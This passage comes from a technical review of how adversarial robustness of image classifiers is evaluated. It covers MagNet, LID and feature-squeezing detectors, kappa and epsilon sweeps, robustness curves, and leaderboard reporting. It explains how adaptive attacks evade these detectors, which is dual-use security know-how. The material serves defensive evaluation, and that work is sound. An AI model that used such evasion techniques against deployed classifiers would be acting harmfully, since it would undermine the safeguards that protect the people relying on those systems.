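| Both | 97.55% | 66.3% |

The larger autoencoders made the defence stronger against CW but slightly weaker against EAD. A developer who tested only with CW would have counted that change as an improvement. The probability checks helped against both attacks but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than one percentage point.

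Meng and Chen accept that MagNet fails against an attacker who knows all its parameters. They claim it is robust against one who knows the design but not the trained parameters, based on a test with eight autoencoders. Accuracy was about zero when the attack and the defence used the same autoencoder, and above 90% when they used different ones. Choosing the autoencoder at random gave about 81%, as expected if the attacker guesses correctly one time in eight. They removed the detectors for this test and used only a kappa of 0.

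Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, attacked the whole defence under the same assumption about the attacker's knowledge. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for images that would fool the classifier after every reformer and pass every detector. Their detectors were stricter than the real ones, rejecting 1% of ordinary images instead of 0.1%, so an image that passed them was more likely to pass the real ones.

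With randomly chosen target classes and a kappa of only 1, the attack succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. Compared with attacking an undefended model, the average L2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. CW had barely worked on MNIST when it ignored the defence, even at kappa values up to 40, so knowing the design of the defence helped far more than raising kappa.

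### High confidence without a visible change

A third detector measures how an image's neighbours are spread out inside the network. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, compare the network's response to an image with its responses to a batch of ordinary images. They find the k nearest neighbours and estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from their distances:

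LID = -1 / average of log( r(i) / r(k) )

Here r(i) is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and r(k) is the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours. If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is about 1.7. If they are at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, it is about 26. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away, as tends to happen in spaces with many dimensions.

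Ma and colleagues found higher LID values for adversarial examples than for ordinary or randomly noisy images. They trained a simple classifier on the LID values from every layer. Its AUC against CW was 99.2% on MNIST and 98.9% on CIFAR-10. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless image.

They also ran an adaptive attack that tried to lower the LID at one layer while fooling the model. The attack never beat the full detector. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to a poor search. The LID depends on which images are the nearest neighbours, and these can change as the attack alters the image, so a step away from the current neighbours may be in the wrong direction overall. The attack had no distortion limit, so its complete failure should have been a warning that the search was poor.

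Athalye and colleagues then ignored the detector and built high-confidence adversarial examples against the CIFAR-10 classifier, keeping the L-infinity distortion small. Accuracy fell to 2% within an epsilon of 0.015, about half the usual limit. The detector accepted 97% of these images, compared with 98% of ordinary images. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives 5% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.031. A larger epsilon cannot make the best attack weaker, so the two figures probably come from different runs.

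High confidence need not mean a large or visible change, because an undefended CIFAR-10 model's logits can change so steeply that a small distortion produces a wide margin. The researchers who proposed LID told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence, so the result refutes the idea of using LID as one, not a security claim by those researchers.

### Training a detector on several strengths

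Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a detector does better when it has seen high-confidence examples in training. Using 1,000 images from each dataset, they first trained a separate detector for each attack and kappa value, and tested it on the same attack at the same kappa. They then trained one detector per attack on a mixture of all five kappa values. The table gives the share of untargeted attacks that the detectors caught.

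| Kappa | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-10, EAD | CIFAR-10, CW, mixed training | MNIST, CW | MNIST, CW, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 42.9% | 44.6% | 58.6% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 60.4% | 43.1% | 53.8% | 44.8% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 46.9% | 42.7% | 36.8% | 31.1% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 44.3% | 43.7% | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% | 48.9% | 39.2% |

The original tests on CIFAR-10 had used CW at a kappa of 0, which is by far the easiest case in the table to detect. Detection had fallen by half once kappa reached 20, even though the detector had trained on exactly that attack. On MNIST, detection was lowest at a kappa of 30 and recovered at 40, so the strongest setting was again not the hardest to detect.

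Mixed training gave the detector five times as many adversarial examples but did not help at high kappa on CIFAR-10, and it removed most of the advantage at low kappa. Lu, Chen and Yu call the result surprising and do not explain it. One possibility is that high-confidence examples have LID values much like those of ordinary images. Training a simple classifier to detect them would then mean losing a rule that works well at low kappa.

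The problem looks milder when measured by AUC. For CW on CIFAR-10 at a kappa of 30, the AUC was 82.9%, but the detector caught only 43.3% of the attacks. AUC averages over every possible threshold, while a working detector has to use a single threshold. Lu, Chen and Yu do not give the false-alarm rate, so their detection rates cannot be compared directly with those for feature squeezing.

They also transferred attacks from a different network. At a kappa of 0, few of these images fooled the model even without a detector. At a kappa of 40 on MNIST, the detector caught 36% of the CW images and the model correctly classified another 2%, so about 61% got through. About 68% of the EAD images got through. On CIFAR-10, only about 10% of the CW images and 19% of the EAD images got through, mainly because most of the transferred images did not fool the classifier.

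### What surviving an oblivious sweep does not show

An informed attacker can do anything an oblivious one can, so a defence that fails an oblivious sweep within its stated limit also fails against informed attackers. Surviving the sweep is much weaker evidence of robustness. MagNet survived CW at every kappa tested in its original evaluation, but it later failed against EAD and against an informed attack at a kappa of 1.

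A sweep may also overstate the danger if the real attacker has few attempts, because a detector can flag the failed ones. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing flagged 22% of attacked images that had not fooled the model. If attempts were independent, five such failures would raise at least one alarm about 71% of the time. Five ordinary images would do so about 22% of the time, so an operator would still need a way to tell attackers from ordinary users.

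A tester can make a sweep of a detector more informative as follows:

1. Fix the false-alarm rate on ordinary images first, and keep the threshold the same at every strength.
2. At each strength, count the rejected images, the correctly classified ones and the ones that got through with a wrong label. A single accuracy figure hides whether the filter or the detector did the work.
3. Use small steps in kappa or epsilon, and add more values around any dip in accuracy.
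4. Run EAD as well as CW, with targeted and untargeted versions of both.
5. If the detector trained on attacks, include attacks and kappa values that it did not see in training.
6. Attack a copy of the whole defence, with a term in the loss for the detector's score. Start at a low kappa and keep the search within the limit.
7. If the adaptive attack does worse than the oblivious one, improve its search before drawing any conclusion.

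Athalye and colleagues advise designing the adaptive attack only after the defence is final. If the developers change the defence in response to an attack, the tester needs a new attack for the new version.

The need to test detectors against informed attackers was well established by 2021. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review and experimental comparison, classifies attackers by their knowledge of the detector, much as Carlini and Wagner do. Attack strength is a separate question, and the experiments from 2017 and 2018 do not show whether developers in 2025 and 2026 routinely test detectors across a range of strengths. Anyone judging a recent detector should check which kappa values and budgets its developers used, because a high detection rate at one default setting does not show how well the detector works at others.

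## Reporting strength and visibility together

The clearest way to report an epsilon sweep is a graph of robust accuracy against budget. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves to replace accuracy at a single budget. A vertical line marks the limit the evaluator fixed in advance.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, save computation because a better attack can only lower a model's curve. If a new model's curve under a short attack is already below an established model's curve under a thorough one, a longer attack on the new model cannot change the result. In their example, the evaluator could reject the new model after 4,000 passes per image instead of 12,000. A higher curve for the new model would prove little, since the difference may only reflect the weaker attack.

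For a kappa sweep, the evaluator should plot the success rate against measured distortion and label each point with its kappa.

Since an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting its mean or median distortion instead of its success rate. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, prefer the median because a few extreme images hardly affect it, and because it is the distortion budget at which the model misclassifies half the images.

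If the attack fails on more than half the images, the median is infinite, so the evaluator should state a cutoff and give the success rate within it.

### Two models and ten images

Suppose an evaluator attacks two models on the same ten images and records the smallest successful change to each image, in units of 1/255. A 0 means the model misclassifies the image without any attack.

- Model A: 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 14, 20, 40
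- Model B: 0, 0, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12

Robust accuracy at each budget is the share of images that need a larger change.

| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 2/255 | 80% | 80% |
| 4/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 80% |
| 10/255 | 40% | 30% |
| 12/255 | 30% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 20% | 0% |
| 40/255 | 0% | 0% |

At 8/255, model B looks much better. At 16/255, model A still classifies two images correctly, while model B classifies none correctly. An evaluator who reported only one of these budgets would hide that the curves cross.

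The medians are 7.5 for model A and 10 for model B, so they favour B, as does the result at 8/255. Reporting the median alongside that result would seem to confirm B's lead without showing that B collapses at 12/255. The means favour A, at 11 to B's 8.2, but this is because of one image. If A's last image had needed a change of 12 instead of 40, the means would be equal.

The area under the curve has the same weakness because it equals the mean. Each image raises the curve by one step until the budget reaches that image's distance.

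The success rate for model B at 8/255 depends on which images the evaluator counts. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) leaves out images the model already misclassified, which gives 0%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by all images, which gives 20%. Robust accuracy is 80% in both cases, so it is the safer number to report.

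Model B's distances are bunched just above 8, as they might be if its designers had trained it for that budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, saw a milder version of this in models trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The slope of each curve changed at about the training budget, which they consider a possible sign of overfitting to that budget.

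### Crossings between real models

Risse and colleagues also compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10, using small networks and PGD attacks. The table shows robust accuracy, calculated from their error rates.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
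| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that researchers normally use for CIFAR-10.

Testing a few more budgets does not rule out further crossings. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two separate lists of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier wins at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. They place inputs on a line and choose their distances from each classifier's single boundary so that the curves drop in turn and cross repeatedly. Real curves are unlikely to be so contrived, but the proof shows that a fine grid is safer than a coarse one.

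Dong and colleagues found that the accuracy ranking of two well-known CIFAR-10 defences, Mądry and colleagues' PGD training and TRADES (a variant of adversarial training), reversed as epsilon increased. TRADES was more accurate at an epsilon of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Under iterative FGSM, TRADES did better on both accuracy at 8/255 (56.8% against 48.3%) and median distance (0.037 against 0.030), so the reversal can't be seen from either number. However, an epsilon of 0.15 is about 38/255, where the changes are obvious, so the reversal matters only if the attacker can use visible changes.

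If accuracy at one budget and median distance rank two models differently, the models' accuracy curves must cross. In the same experiment, a model trained with a provable guarantee at 2/255 kept 34.3% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 23.5% for a model that averages its predictions over random noise. But the noise-averaging model had the larger median distance, 0.018 against 0.016, so it was more accurate at about 4/255.

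More recent models show the same disagreement. Mura and colleagues attacked nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. One model kept 71.7% accuracy at 8/255 and another kept 65.2%, but the second had the larger median distance, 13.2/255 compared with 12.3/255. The second model therefore probably becomes more accurate than the first somewhere between 8/255 and 13/255, but this isn't certain, because the medians come from the images used to tune the attack and the accuracies from a separate set of 1,000.

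### Adding visibility to the curve

The budget on the horizontal axis does not show how the altered images look. An evaluator can add that information in four ways:

1. Give a perceptual score for the altered images beside each point, choosing the metric before seeing the results.
2. Print images at every strength, drawn at random in advance. Use the same originals each time, and include those on which the attack failed.
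3. Mark the limit on the graph and state whether it comes from custom, from the attacker's situation or from viewers.
4. Test with people if the conclusion depends on what they notice or which class they see.

A claim that every successful attack on a model is obvious has to be tested with human viewers, because a perceptual score only approximates their judgement. Viewers aren't needed to show that a model keeps 50% accuracy at an epsilon of 8/255.

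Printing randomly chosen images at every attack strength prevents a common mismatch, in which a paper shows clean-looking images from a weak setting but reports the success rate of a strong one. Some papers also print the change alone, multiplied by a constant and added to grey. This shows where the attack altered the image but exaggerates how visible the change is.

The perceptual score depends on which images the evaluator averages. A minimum-norm attack may fool the model on one image with a change of 2/255 and on another with 16/255. Both count as model failures at a budget of 16/255, even though the first image was changed by only 2/255. Averaging over both images is right for an attacker who stops at the smallest successful change, but it understates how visible the changes would be if the attacker always used the full budget. The evaluator should therefore say which kind of attack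 produced the images.

In the invented example, changing every pixel value by 12/255 is enough to break all of model B's images, and gives a PSNR of about 26.5 dB. Breaking model A's last image takes a change of 40/255, which gives a PSNR of about 16 dB. Part of model A's advantage is therefore at strengths where the changes would be easy to see. That part could still matter on a site where people upload altered pictures and nobody minds the noise.

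A second mark can show where the labels begin to conflict. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest L-infinity distance between images of different classes and found 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Changing each of the two closest traffic-sign images by half that distance, about 9/255, can make them identical, and the customary limit for CIFAR-10 is close to this value. Because the mark depends only on the closest pair, it is a reason to check the labels rather than a ceiling on accuracy.

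### Comparing attacks at equal success

In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose reporting success and visibility as an operating curve instead of at one epsilon. They run each attack at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and plot its success rate against an image-quality score. One attack is better than another if its images have higher quality at the same success rate, or if it succeeds more often at the same quality.

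The experiments use transfer attacks on ImageNet models. The table gives results for three attacks at the usual budget of 16/255. NIQE measures how natural an image looks by itself. Lower is better for both metrics.

| Attack | Success rate | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | 8.29 |
| MI-FGSM (iterative FGSM with momentum) | 42.9% | 0.289 | 13.08 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | 6.75 |

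When all the attacks use the same epsilon, PGD is the least perceptible by LPIPS, and an earlier benchmark of 23 transfer attacks had reached a similar conclusion at that epsilon. PGD has this advantage because it is a weaker attack, with a success rate of only 32%. Dai and colleagues found that the stronger attacks could match that rate at a much smaller epsilon, and that their images then scored better than PGD's.

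Dai and colleagues made a similar comparison at a success rate of about 63%, with a different substitute model. Three attacks designed to be hard to see had LPIPS scores of 0.156, 0.162 and 0.320. OPS combined with their own method, which discourages changes at the full budget, scored 0.042. Much of that advantage probably comes from OPS itself, because adding their method improved the LPIPS of OPS only from 0.293 to 0.257 at 16/255 in the first experiment.

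Each success rate is an average over seven target models and the substitute on which the attack was built. If PGD fooled the substitute every time, it succeeded only about 22% of the time on the other seven. Dai and colleagues did not test human viewers, and the rankings from their nine metrics sometimes conflict. In the table, OPS is the most natural-looking attack by NIQE but the most altered by LPIPS.

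The same kind of graph would suit a defence evaluation, although Dai and colleagues do not use it for that. The evaluator would run the same set of attacks on every defence and draw a curve for each. At an attack success rate of 50%, for example, the better defence forces the attacker to make a more visible change. This comparison is fair only if the attacks search equally well on each defence, since a poor search also leads to larger changes.

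### Reporting on detectors

For a defence that can reject images, the report should include the false-positive (false-alarm) rate. Carlini and colleagues also recommend a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how results on clean images change with the rejection threshold. They point out that some systems are allowed to reject noisy images but others must classify them, so the report should include a separate test with harmless noise.

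To count as a success, an attack must also escape rejection. Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images and 400 of them fool the classifier. The detector rejects 100 of those 400 and all of the other 600. It has caught 70% of the attacked images, but it missed three quarters of those that fooled the classifier, so 300 attacks succeeded.

A graph with separate bands for correct, rejected and successful images at each strength shows this. At zero strength, the rejected band is the false-positive rate.

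### One leaderboard budget or a whole curve

Researchers have long been advised to report curves but have been slow to do so. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results at a single budget, five at a handful, and five covered budgets extensively.

Recent papers vary in how many attack budgets they report. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence based on filtered transformations, gives accuracy at five L-infinity budgets under PGD attacks that ignore the defence. Accuracy falls from 76.1% at 2/255 to 58.6% at 20/255. The paper rightly labels these figures an upper bound and reports adaptive attacks separately. But accuracy is still far above zero at the largest budget, so the results do not show where the defence fails or whether the attack works at large budgets. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of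 how PGD attacks progress, reports accuracy at epsilons of 0.1 and 0.2 and describes robustness as "highly budget-specific".

RobustBench still ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one budget per dataset and norm. Every model faces the same attacks at the same budget, so designers cannot choose one that makes their own models look more robust.

Scionis and colleagues argue that such rankings are unstable. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at ten budgets each. Across the range of budgets, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places under L2 attacks, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places under L-infinity attacks.

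Changes in rank can exaggerate the problem, because models with nearly equal accuracy swap places easily. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair whose L-infinity curves crossed beyond the benchmark's budget. The difference in that pair was not trivial, though, as one ImageNet model led the other by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 and then fell behind at larger budgets.

The choice of norm can matter more than the budget. Under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255, one CIFAR-10 model trained against L-infinity attacks kept 66.5% accuracy, compared with 35.5% for a model trained against L1 attacks. Under L1 attacks with a budget of 12, the first model kept 9.1% and the second 52.0%. RobustBench has no L1 leaderboard, so a user could not learn this from its rankings.

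Computing time used to be a good argument for testing at a single budget. In 2020, Risse and colleagues described calculating curves for large models as very demanding. Mura and colleagues later obtained a whole curve for 128 images in 4.8 seconds, while one run of a comparable fixed-budget attack took 3.6 seconds. Tuning their attack adds about four minutes per configuration, but evaluators only have to do it once per model.

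Scionis and colleagues' attacks also produce complete curves within a limit of 12,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 for a single point. On models not used to design the new attacks, AutoAttack was stronger by only 0.2 percentage points on average at the benchmark's L-infinity budget.

They propose ranking models by area instead. To calculate their index, they find the best distance that any model in the group achieved on each image, then divide the area under a model's curve by the area under the curve for those best distances. If the lists for models A and B give the images in the same order, the best distances average 12.5, so A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.66.

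The index would therefore put A first, even though B is 30 percentage points better at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that area does not show whether a model is robust to small changes or to large ones. A model's score also depends on which other models are in the group, and defences that mask their gradients may score too well because all the attacks use gradients.

Replacing the fixed budget with an area would thus exchange one incomplete number for another. Leaderboards would do better to keep the fixed budget and also publish, for every image, the smallest distance at which an attack succeeded. Anyone choosing a model could then calculate its accuracy at the limit that suits their system.

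### What to include in the report

The next table gives sample entries for an invented test of a CIFAR-10 defence.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Norm | L-infinity for PGD; L2 for CW |
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1, before the model rescales its input |
| Limit and reason | 8/255, for comparison with earlier work; 16/255, because viewers still named the right class |
| Grid | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 32, 64 and 128 out of 255 |
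| Steps | 200 steps of epsilon/50 from 10 random starts; doubling the steps made no difference |
| Kappa | 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40; median lead of 10 logits on the source model |
| Failures | Infinite distance, included in every median |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full; oblivious results in a separate column |
| Goal | Untargeted, plus nine targeted attacks per image |
| Sample size | 1,000 random test images, the same at every strength |
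| Visibility | Median LPIPS at each strength; 20 random images; viewer test at 16/255 |
| Rejection | 5% false positives, with the same threshold throughout |
| Code | Library, version and any changes to the attack |

The last row matters because two implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. Cinà and colleagues score attacks by how close they come to the best known results. On CIFAR-10, an automated form of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

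Several other reporting practices can mislead readers:

- **Rescaled distances.** For ImageNet, Dong and colleagues divide the L2 distortion by the square root of the number of values. Their budget of about 0.032 allows an ordinary L2 distortion of 12.3 in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.
- **Different meanings of "attack strength".** Dong and colleagues use the term for the number of steps or queries. Their graphs of accuracy against attack strength keep epsilon fixed, so they show how quickly an attack works and not how much change a model can withstand.
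- **Averages over separate attacks.** Two attacks that each leave 60% accuracy may fool the model on different images. If they have no successes in common, an attacker who tries both leaves only 20%.
- **Outdated results for older defences.** If a later attack cut a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, Carlini and colleagues advise comparing new work with the 80%.
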